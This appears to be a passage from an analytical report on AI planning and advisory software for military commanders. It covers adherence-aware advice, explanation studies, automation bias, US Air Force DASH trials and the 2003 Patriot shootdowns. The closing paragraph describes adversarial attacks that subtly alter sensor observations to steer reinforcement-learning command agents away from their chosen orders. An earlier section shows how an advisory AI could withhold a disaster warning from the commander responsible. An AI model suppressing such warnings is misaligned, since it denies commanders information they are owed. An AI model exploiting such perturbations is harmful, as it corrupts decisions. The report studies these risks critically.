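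In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, good advice that a person only partly follows leads to a worse result than no advice. The recommended route earns a small bonus but passes through a situation that the person normally avoids and handles badly. The return is 0.50 without advice and 0.55 with perfect adherence. If the person follows just under half of the recommendations, it drops to about 0.27, and the advice helps only when the person follows more than 95 percent of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large. Partial adherence can also help, as in a variant of the example where neither the person's usual policy nor the recommended one is the best possible, and a mixture of the two earns more than either alone.

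The remedy is to include the person's habits in the value estimate. If Q(s, a) is the return expected after action a in situation s, the planner should solve

V(s) = θ maxₐ Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) Σ_b π_base(b | s) Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over the actions b that the person might usually take. This corrects the flaw in the textbook value estimate, which assumes that the commander accepts everything. It is still an ordinary Markov decision process with altered rewards and transitions, so standard algorithms can solve it. In a simulator, an engineer could get the same effect by replacing the planner's order with the commander's usual one at random in a fraction 1 − θ of the steps.

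Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the resulting advice never does worse than the person's usual practice, provided that θ and the usual practice are known. The advice changes in jumps as adherence, θ, falls, and above some threshold the ordinary optimal plan remains the best advice. In their simulation of a machine that needs occasional repair, the threshold was 0.88 for an operator who habitually never repairs it. Below that threshold, ignoring adherence reduced the return by up to 13.34 percent of what was achievable. With a more sensible operator, who usually repaired the machine after it broke down, the loss was at most about 0.5 percent as long as θ was at least 0.35.

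A headquarters would struggle to supply these inputs. No commander has fought enough similar battles to reveal a usual policy for each situation, and adherence during an exercise may differ from adherence in combat. The formula also assumes that each decision to follow or refuse is independent of the others, which is wrong for a commander who decides once, at the start, whether to trust the planner. If such a commander takes the first step of Plan A, they will also take the second, so A is the better advice even if the commander rarely trusts the planner. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet list the case of random decisions that persist over time as unsolved.

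Adjusting the advice without telling the commander also has a practical drawback. If the planner recommends B because it predicts a refusal later, a commander who would have followed A to the end loses 40 points and never learns that A existed. The commander knows more about their own intentions than any estimate of θ can capture. A better display would show both plans and state the condition, for example "A is worth 100 if the artillery moves within 20 minutes, otherwise nothing". The commander can then judge whether that will happen. The adherence model is still useful when nobody has time to read conditions, and for identifying plans that fail if someone skips a step.

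### When to withhold advice

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the model by giving the machine a "defer" action, which leaves the person to do what they would usually do. Adherence now depends on both the situation and the advice, so the model can represent a commander who accepts most suggestions but rarely agrees to a retreat.

To keep the machine from advising at every step, they subtract a penalty β from its reward each time it gives advice. They prove that the best policy then gives advice only when doing so, and continuing to advise well, gains at least β over leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. Someone who can't put a number on β can instead set a limit, such as an average of at most five pieces of advice per operation. The penalty and the limit are related in the same way as those for lost units, with β as the multiplier.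 Penalizing advice makes sense for a headquarters because frequent advice takes up attention, as it did in Price and colleagues' test.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls on a grid of 7 by 20 cells. The players were two simple programs rather than people, one that went for the stars and one that avoided the walls. Each followed most advice with a probability of 0.9, but followed advice to make the most abrupt climb with a probability of 0.7. With β at 0.3, the machine mostly left the star collector alone in the first part of the map, which contained almost only stars, and the cautious player alone in the second part, which was nearly all walls. The advice therefore matched each player's weakness, though an officer's behavior is far harder to learn than that of a program with one fixed habit.

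Learning how often a person follows advice takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues' upper bound on the number of games needed to learn this grows with the square of both the number of situations and the length of the game. For a commander, engineers would have to settle for rough estimates of how often they follow broad kinds of advice.

This rule for silence can also make the planner withhold the most important message. In a single decision, the expected gain from advice is roughly the adherence multiplied by the improvement if the person follows it. Suppose β is 6 points. A routine suggestion worth 10 points with an adherence of 0.9 has an expected gain of 9, so the planner makes it. A warning worth 50 points with an adherence of 0.1 has an expected gain of 5, so the planner withholds it. Chen and colleagues accept this result because they consider advice unnecessary when the person is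 unlikely to take it. That is a poor reason to withhold a warning of disaster from a commander who is responsible for the outcome. A separate threshold for severe losses, with no deduction for low adherence, would solve the problem.

An empty screen is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the current plan is good, that the planner predicts the commander would refuse its recommendation, or that the data link has failed. A line showing when the software last checked the plan, and with what result, would let the commander tell these cases apart without taking much attention.

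### Fewer choices in a wildfire game

Adherence stops being a problem if the person can choose only among options the machine has already selected. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with 1,600 people recruited online, who played 16,000 games in total.

The game shows a forest of 10 by 10 tiles, some of them on fire. The number of trees on a healthy tile, from one to nine, shows how easily it catches fire from a burning neighbour. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire may spread. A tile burns for three turns unless the player puts it out. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire dies out.

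A deep Q-network, trained on 150,000 simulated games, estimated the return of putting out each burning tile. The system rescaled these estimates so that the best tile had a score of 1 and the worst 0. It then let the player choose any tile whose score was within ε of the best and greyed out the rest:

allowed tiles = { a : q(s, a) ≥ 1 − ε }

Here q(s, a) is the rescaled score. The system also added a small random boost to every score except the best. At ε = 1, players could choose any burning tile, and at ε close to 0 they could usually choose only the tile the network scored highest. Every participant played ten games with a mix of settings, and the researchers paid a bonus to the best tenth.

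The best results came at an ε of about 0.1, where players earned a reward 29.65 percent higher than people who played without help and 2.31 percent higher than the network playing by itself. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so these percentages are reductions in the number of tiles lost. If unaided players lost 50 tiles, the network alone would lose about 36 and the assisted players about 35. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore comes from the network, and the human contribution is small but statistically significant. The 2.31 percent may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many settings tends to favour a lucky one and Straitouri and colleagues report no separate round of games at the chosen setting.

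The people had no information that the network lacked, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes among tiles that it scored almost equally. A commander often has extra information, such as a message that reached only one headquarters. That could increase the human contribution, but it also makes the restriction more dangerous. If the software in the Mahomes story had greyed out plan Bravo, the major could not have chosen it after the captain's message got through. Players in the experiment could not override the system, so the results do not show whether the gain would persist if they could. Someone with command authority would still need to be able to choose the excluded options.

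The rescaling can make a mediocre order look acceptable when another order is disastrous. Suppose three orders have expected returns of −30, −33 and −50. The middle one scores 0.85 and is dropped at ε = 0.1. If the worst order had a return of −80, the middle one would score 0.94 and stay in. A military version would do better to measure the gap between orders in units lost or chance of success.

Someone also has to find the right ε. Straitouri and colleagues' algorithm divides the range of possible values into intervals, tests the midpoint of each, discards the intervals that do clearly worse and halves the rest. They tuned a single ε for all situations in the wildfire task, which they call a toy game, and one run they show had a budget of 30,000 games. No headquarters could run that many operations to tune ε, so it would have to choose the value in exercises or with simulated officers.

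### Ways to explain a recommendation

A commander who can refuse or amend a proposal needs to know what it depends on. One method is to split the reward into parts. Instead of one estimate of the return, the planner learns a separate estimate for each kind of reward, and these add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c stands for a kind of reward, such as crossings or lost units. In the earlier wadi example, the parts show why Plan A outscored Plan B: it gained 20 points more from crossings and 30 more from enemy losses, while its four additional lost units cost only 40. An officer can reject that trade without knowing anything about neural networks. The method covers only what is in the reward, so it could not reveal that Plan A leaves too few units to hold Objective Lion.

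The software can show the commander how risky each plan is by simulating it many times and displaying the range of results, including the worst runs. An expected value alone doesn't show this risk, because a value of 60 could mean a certain 60, or a 60 percent chance of 100 and a 40 percent chance of nothing. The software should also show how uncertain its figures are. If 20 of 30 runs succeed, the 95 percent margin of error around the 67 percent success rate is about 17 percentage points either way, not counting any errors in the simulator.

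Turning an order into words is easy when the planner has few choices. "Tanks: attack towards area 5" covers everything the ten-choice TigerClaw agents decide. Explaining the reason for an order is harder, because a language model might add "to cut off the enemy reserve", which sounds right to an officer even though the policy may have ignored the reserve. Staff can test the stated reason by removing the reserve from the simulated situation and asking for a new recommendation. If the order stays the same, it did not depend on the reserve, so the reserve was probably not the reason for it.

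Another approach is to write the policy itself as a short program, with rules such as "If an enemy column is less than 30 minutes from a bridge and a tank company can arrive first, send the company." Officers can read these rules before an operation and look for cases where they fail. However, the readable version is often a simplified copy, or surrogate, of the network that makes the decisions. A copy that agrees with the network in 95 percent of situations may differ in the unusual ones where the commander wants an explanation. If the program makes the decisions itself, its rules accurately explain them, but it may perform worse. The hand-written rule in Palmas's experiment is short enough to check with a calculator, but it let through more damage than the network did.

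### Do explanations help people predict an agent?

People can find an explanation satisfying without understanding the agent any better, so researchers often ask them to predict what it will do next. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people with no training in AI this way. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, in which it had to attack one of four areas on each turn, and predicted each of its 14 choices before seeing it.

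One group saw only the agent's actions and their results. Another also saw bars for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy or friendly forts. A third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. The researchers made these maps by altering one feature at a time, such as removing a tank, and measuring how much the estimates changed. The last group saw both the bars and the maps.

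That last group described the agent's method significantly better than the group without explanations. The effect on participants' predictions of the agent's choices was much less clear. Accuracy depended mainly on the situation, and no group improved over the session. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, every group did no better than random guessing. At one point 77 percent of participants guessed wrong. Many expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friend, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. In three other decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation had the lowest accuracy and those with none had the highest. The full display also took longer to use than expected from the times for the two separate displays, and its users ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions,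 more than the commander has in the bridge example.

The reward bars helped a few people find a fault in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly forces even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen the bars. The cause was the training method, which estimated returns for a policy that sometimes acted at random and so sometimes hit its own side. The random actions stopped when training ended, but the estimates still reflected them. This is the adherence problem in reverse, since the estimates included later deviations that no longer happened.

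More recent evidence on prediction is more favourable. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's behaviour and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed wrong, and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's method, the odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times those with no explanation or with either of two simpler kinds. For example, if 30 percent of answers were correct without the method's explanations, between 63 and 89 percent would be correct with them. Participants' accuracy with the method did not differ significantly from that of people who read explanations by human experts.

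The two studies are hard to compare. The 2025 participants predicted an action just after reading about the behaviour they were watching, whereas Anderson and colleagues' participants had to apply what they had learned to the next decision. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also used the more demanding order, with nine explained examples followed by new situations without explanations. Participants who had seen its baseline explanations predicted 68.62 percent of actions correctly. Scores also depend on the number of possible actions. A random guess is right a quarter of the time with four actions, but less than 1 percent of the time with 144. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares a game with 144 actions with Anderson and colleagues' data. A planner with 100,000 combined orders would need a score that gives credit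 for near misses, such as predicting the right group but a neighbouring area.

Trust ratings are a weaker measure. In *ReShap* (2026), a study of readable policies for Atari games, participants work out the agent's next action from the policy and, separately, rate their trust in clips of its play on a five-point scale. A high rating is good only if the agent deserves it, so ratings need to be compared with how often the agent is right.

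For a commander, finding the cause of a bad recommendation may be more useful than predicting the next one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests whether people without AI expertise can identify which features of a situation led an agent to act wrongly. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a related measure, whether people can say what would have to change for the agent to choose differently. Staff would need no special equipment to use this measure in an exercise. They could ask an officer what would make the planner give up the northern route, make that change in the simulator, and see whether the recommendation changes.

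## How commanders use the advice

An officer who can predict a planner's next recommendation may still accept a bad one or refuse a good one. The quality of the planner's options and the quality of the commander's final decision therefore need separate measurements, though a simple calculation connects them. Suppose that the planner's advice is right with probability q and that the commander, deciding alone, would be right with probability h. The commander accepts right advice with probability u and wrong advice with probability v, and decides alone after a refusal. Then

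P(right decision) = q [ u + (1 − u) h ] + (1 − q)(1 − v) h

Suppose the planner is right 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9) and the commander alone is right 70 percent of the time (h = 0.7). A commander who accepts all the advice is right 90 percent of the time. One who accepts 95 percent of the right advice and half of the wrong advice is right about 92 percent of the time, which is better than either alone. If the commander accepted only 80 percent of the right advice and still half of the wrong advice, the result would drop to 88 percent, which is worse than accepting everything.

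A high v is a sign of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A low u means unjustified rejection, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. With a good planner, the commander has to be very selective, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. The formula also assumes that the commander judges every situation equally well. Checking helps less if the planner's mistakes come in situations that are hard for people too, and more if the commander has a report that the planner lacks.

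Across many fields, people are not very good at this kind of selection. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a faked image. The combination tended to gain where people alone were better than the AI. The wildfire players who slightly outscored the network are an exception, but they could not refuse the machine's shortlist.

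### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published figures on military staff and planning software from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools. Over two weeks, software teams then write programs to help with one part of the job, and battle managers try the programs in similar battles and tell the teams what to change.

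| Trial | Task for the software | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend what can be done about an object, such as a target | Crews with tools decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | Recommendations 16 times faster | 30 times as many; two vendors produced over 6,000 each | Software errors on par with human errors |
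| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | More than the humans; no figure | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for humans |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One officer's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and courses of action | No figure | No figure | No figure |

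The seven-fold gain in DASH 1 is the table's only measurement of people and software deciding together. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that American and Canadian battle managers fought one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. Practice may account for some of the improvement, though probably not for a factor of seven. If half the crews had started with the tools, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools. The quality figures describe the software's answers, so they don't show whether the crews made fewer mistakes with it.

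### Six thousand options for twenty problems

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem, so in practice only the few at the top of the list matter. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team that leads the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). The Air Force has not published how good the top-ranked options were or how often operators chose them.

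Ohlund also said that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, gave different numbers in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. This makes the software 120 times faster for the whole set and 400 times faster per plan. Ohlund may have timed a longer part of the process, but neither officer defined the measure, so their figures should not be compared directly.

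The officers also emphasize different things about the quality of the software's plans. Ohlund said the software's error rate was comparable to humans'. One vendor's recommendations were about 70 percent viable and valid, and he said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude stressed that some of the machines' plans would not have worked and that their faults were subtle. His example, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

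Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, the squadron commander, told DefenseScoop that the software got some answers wrong because the Air Force had not given it any weather data. A person would think of the weather unprompted, but an operator checking the software's plan has to notice, under time pressure, what is missing from a plan that otherwise looks sound. The Air Force has not released the share of such faults that operators caught, which would be a direct estimate of 1 − v in the formula.

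### The best machine and the typical crew

Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH 3, 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those from people. The task was harder than matching a weapon to a target, because each plan had to account for risk, fuel, timing, routes and supporting forces.

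The comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance. Six companies and one military team built tools for the trial, and the Air Force has published a viability figure for only one of them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund cautioned that the company with the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People did that work beforehand, so the software's one-minute time does not include it.

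The battle managers had about 20 pages to read before the experiment and an hour to solve problems that involved space, cyber and naval forces as well as aircraft. Most had trained only for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put them under stress, and the unclassified network and data were unfamiliar to them. According to Ohlund, the humans often forgot or misremembered the new information, while the best software retained all of it.

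Testing crews under pressure on unfamiliar problems is reasonable, since they would face both in a war. The 48 percent figure is a reason for concern about crews that have to plan outside their own field at short notice, but a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do work they know. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model of the process.

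Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation of the plans to the Air Force. The service has not named the judges, published their criteria or said whether they knew which plans came from a machine. It also has not said how many operators took part. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the organisers rotated American, Canadian and British operators of varying rank and experience through the trial. If only a few people wrote the human plans, one weak crew could have changed the average substantially.

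The 97 percent figure describes the software's plans before any operator chose or changed one. Operators did work with the tools in the trial, and one of them, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Her changes might have repaired faults in the software's plans or introduced new ones. The Air Force has not published a third figure that could settle this, the viability of the plans the crews finally adopted.

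No public account identifies a DASH tool as a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the tools in DASH 1 as agentic AI, meaning software that takes the initiative to perform tasks. The DASH 3 organisers watched for language-model hallucinations and reported none.

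### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software from different companies had to pass results from one task to the next, from possible actions to weapons to a full course of action. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, told Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they finished five or six.

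His team had practiced for a week in the meantime, and the developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. A crew in the field would not have that support. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. He also mentioned more viable options but did not say what share of the options were viable.

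The July trial had better instruments. According to Henley, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured the decision process in real time in both the baseline runs and the runs with the vendors' tools, but the release doesn't include the measurements. Ohlund wants future trials to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where battle managers must weigh one aim against another. Such problems are closer to a commander's job than matching weapons to targets, but rating answers as viable or not viable will miss more of what matters in them.

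### Correcting learned drones at an airport

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that paired people with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the simulation, five drones defend an airport against one attacker, and they win if they disable it before it enters a restricted zone. Their radar sometimes misses the attacker, and each drone can disable it only from within ten metres, so the defenders have to anticipate its path.

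A person can steer the drones by clicking points on a map for them to fly to. Eleven people provided demonstrations this way. The learned agents used a refinement of the deep Q-network.

| Who controlled the drones | Wins, attacker on a fixed route | Wins, attacker on a varied route |
|---|---|---|
| People | 62% | 64% |
| Hand-written rule | 60% | 53% |
| Learned agents | About 90% | About 80% |

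The learned agents clearly did better than the participants, but the participants were not air defence experts, and their scores partly reflect how well they could manage five drones with a mouse.

People could also supervise drones that had already learned the task and take over when they disliked what a drone was doing. Islam and colleagues recorded 500 such runs and used them to train a new agent. It won more than 80 percent of battles after 1,000 practice battles, while an agent without this help needed 5,000 or more and performed about 10 percent worse. The same number of runs with people in full control helped significantly less, perhaps because people make corrections mostly when a competent agent goes wrong.

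Islam and colleagues conclude that human-AI collaboration outperforms both human control and full autonomy. However, the 10 percent gain was achieved by an agent that had learned from the corrections and then flew without a supervisor. This result supports the idea that a commander's corrections can improve a planner over time, but it is much weaker evidence that correcting a planner during a battle makes the commander more likely to win.

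### A capable teammate that people disliked

Corrections and acceptance both depend on whether people want to work with the agent. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a single score and can give each other only a limited number of hints, so they must work out what a partner meant by a hint.

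Twenty-nine people played with two agents without knowing which was which. One followed hand-written rules, and the other had been trained with a reinforcement learning method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but the participants clearly preferred the rule-based agent. They rated the learned one worse on nearly every measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood it.

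The study had so few players that it could have missed a modest difference in score, so it does not prove that the two agents were equally good. It does show that skill in a game is not enough to make people like a partner. The consequences could be worse for an advisory planner, because officers will seldom follow its advice if they dislike it, whereas the Hanabi agent's moves counted whether or not its partner liked them.

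Operators' trust in the software doesn't prove its quality either. Henley reports that trust rose steadily during DASH 3 as operators gained experience with the tools. This growing trust would be justified if 97 percent of a tool's plans were viable, but operators could also have come to trust a worse tool because it was quick and easy to use.

### Who accepts too much and who refuses too much

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) measured both errors in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then in most cases saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser, for example as highly competent or thoroughly tested. They also scored each participant's AI background, based on familiarity,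 knowledge and experience with AI.

Participants with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Whether participants switched their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described.

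A short introduction to AI could therefore make some officers trust a planner too readily. The experiment does not establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random but could not assign people's backgrounds. People who know a little about AI may differ from those who know nothing in age, education or enthusiasm for technology. The participants were also members of the public who risked nothing if they answered wrongly. Still, the result is a good reason to measure how training courses for officers affect u and v, instead of assuming that any instruction helps.

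### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automation bias has had fatal consequences in air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. In April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects using hand-written rules, not a learned policy, but its crews had to decide whether to trust it, as commanders do with a learned planner.

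The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found in 2004 that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft electronically but received no reply identifying it as friendly. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and covered little about false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have corrected the mistake.

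The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It described the system's operating procedure as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot's designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

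With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier produces a dangerous share of false alarms. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so roughly three alarms in ten would be false. A crew that knew only that the software correctly identified 99.99 percent of friendly aircraft would trust its alarms far too much.

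Automation bias is only part of the explanation. A more sceptical crew would still have had one minute to decide, a failed identification system and poor communications. Doubt improves a decision only if the person has time to check the advice and some independent information to check it against. Likewise, a commander has no independent way to check a planner's advice if every screen in the headquarters uses the same data as the planner.

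### More time to think, or more decisions

Supporters of planning software argue that it gives commanders more time for work that needs human judgement. Colonel Jonathan Zall of the Air Force team told Breaking Defense that the tools free operators for high-level decisions "that require moral judgement". The opposing argument is that an organisation will use the time saved to make more decisions, either by choice or because an enemy with similar software forces it to.

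A hypothetical headquarters shows how both can happen. Requests for a decision arrive every 15 minutes and each takes the staff 12 minutes, so they are busy 80 percent of the time. Software then cuts the work to four minutes per decision. If requests keep arriving at the old rate, the staff are busy only 27 percent of the time. If their superiors respond by sending a request every five minutes, the staff are as busy as before, but they make 12 decisions an hour instead of four and spend a third as long on each.

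In Captain Sochia's account of MASH, his team used the saved time to complete more tasks rather than to review one task for longer. They completed five or six tasks in under an hour, or roughly ten minutes for each, including whatever checking they did. Finney told SIGNAL Media that the number of available decisions was great and that they came "faster and faster". He meant this as praise, but it also describes a rising workload.

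Assistance has made the work feel easier in experiments where the number of tasks does not grow. Participants in Islam and colleagues' study reported lower mental demand, less time pressure and less effort when they corrected trained drones than when they steered all of them. But steering five drones by hand is demanding, and drones that usually win leave their supervisor little to do. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants used drones to assess disaster casualties and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with an AI assistant. Those three ratings do not include time pressure, on which the two arguments differ.

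Advice also takes time to read, as it did in Price and colleagues' test. The Air Force could examine this with trained crews, since its 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data in DASH 2. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the July 2026 trial, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's cognitive resources, but the releases include no workload scores for either trial. On the public evidence, software can save staff time on a given task, but whether a commander keeps that time depends on who sets the pace.

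### Losing the skill to plan

A commander who seldom plans without software may also become worse at planning. Ohlund distinguishes between tools used with a person who helps to develop the options and an arrangement he calls "human-on-the-loop", in which the computer prepares, sorts and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes only the final decision. Both have a human in the loop by the usual definition, but the person gets less practice at planning in the second.

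No published study seems to have measured officers' planning skill before and after long use of such software. Medicine provides a rough parallel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards.

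The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a polyp is also a quick visual task, while planning a military operation draws on many kinds of knowledge. The parallel is still worrying, because the change appeared within months and in doctors who had learned the skill long before they had the tool. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army raises a related concern about COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), warning against overreliance on algorithmic outputs. He argues from military theory and history.

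Operators can also learn from the software's suggestions. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something. The trial made him consider satellites, ships and cyber operations too, but he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Suggestions that introduce an operator to unfamiliar systems are therefore often the hardest for him to check.

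Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of buying the Air Force's command systems, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wanted to begin with narrow uses of AI, for which operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. That sense comes largely from having done the work themselves. If it fades, commanders will miss more of the planner's mistakes, even if the planner makes no more than before. The Air Force could measure any loss by asking the same crews to plan without the tools again after a year of using them, and comparing the results with its existing baseline runs.

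## When the situation differs from training

A planner that is right 90 percent of the time in exercises may do much worse in a battle unlike the ones it trained on. With the planner's help, the selective commander from the earlier calculation makes the right decision in about 92 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent alone. If the planner's accuracy drops to 40 percent and the commander still accepts 95 percent of right advice and half of wrong advice, the commander is right in only about 60 percent of cases. At those acceptance rates, the commander would do better alone whenever the planner's accuracy is below about 55 percent.

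Such a drop can happen because the simulator was wrong, the situation is new, or an opponent is feeding the planner false information. In the bridge example, suppose the planner recommends sending the tank company along a river track, and 90 percent of the simulated runs succeed.

| Cause | Example | What the commander sees | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator was wrong | Tanks manage 8 km/h on the muddy track, not the simulated 20 | A correct map and a 90 percent forecast | The company falls behind its predicted position |
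| The situation is new | The enemy has a vehicle that lays its own bridge, and the simulator has no such vehicle | A correct map, perhaps with an unfamiliar symbol, and a 90 percent forecast | Staff remove the vehicle from the picture and the recommendation stays the same |
| An opponent supplies false information | Altered reports put the enemy reserve on the wrong road | A false map that looks normal and a 90 percent forecast | A source that the opponent has not reached contradicts the map |

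The forecast is the same in every row because the software calculates it from its own simulator and the reports it has received. Neither includes the mud, the missing vehicle or the true position of the reserve.

The policy's own probabilities give no warning either. A policy network usually gives each possible order a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

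Scores of 6, 2 and 1 for three orders give the first a probability of about 98 percent. The probabilities always add up to 1, and none of them represents the chance that the situation is unfamiliar. In a strange situation the scores may be meaningless, but the formula still converts them into a confident choice. Even when the software has a range of outcomes to show, Corbett notes in *AGAMOTTO* that the Army's command systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty.

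### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulators leave things out even when they have no programming errors like those that let TigerClaw tanks cross impassable ground. RIDE can simulate weather, but Corbett did not use this feature in his first prototype. An agent trained in that prototype would not learn to avoid tracks that turn to mud in the rain.

Small errors accumulate over a battle. Suppose that at each step, reality has a 1 percent chance of departing from the simulation in some way that matters. The chance of no departure is about 87 percent over 14 steps (0.99¹⁴), but only about 5 percent over the roughly 300 steps of an OpSim battle. Forecasts for the next few minutes are therefore more reliable than forecasts of the final result, which is another reason to replan over a moving horizon.

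The published TigerClaw results all come from simulation, so nobody knows how large the gap between simulation and reality is for these planners. Researchers could get a rough idea by replaying a plan from one of the laboratory's two simulated versions of the battle in the other and comparing the losses. Even if the losses matched, both simulators could share the same error.

### Slightly altered observations

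Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues tested command agents with false inputs in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*. They trained the agents on accurate observations, then slightly altered each observation before it reached the policy network, as an enemy who had broken into the sensors might. They calculated the alterations to push the network away from the order it would otherwise have favoured, and looked for changes small enough that a person inspecting the map image would be unlikely to notice them.

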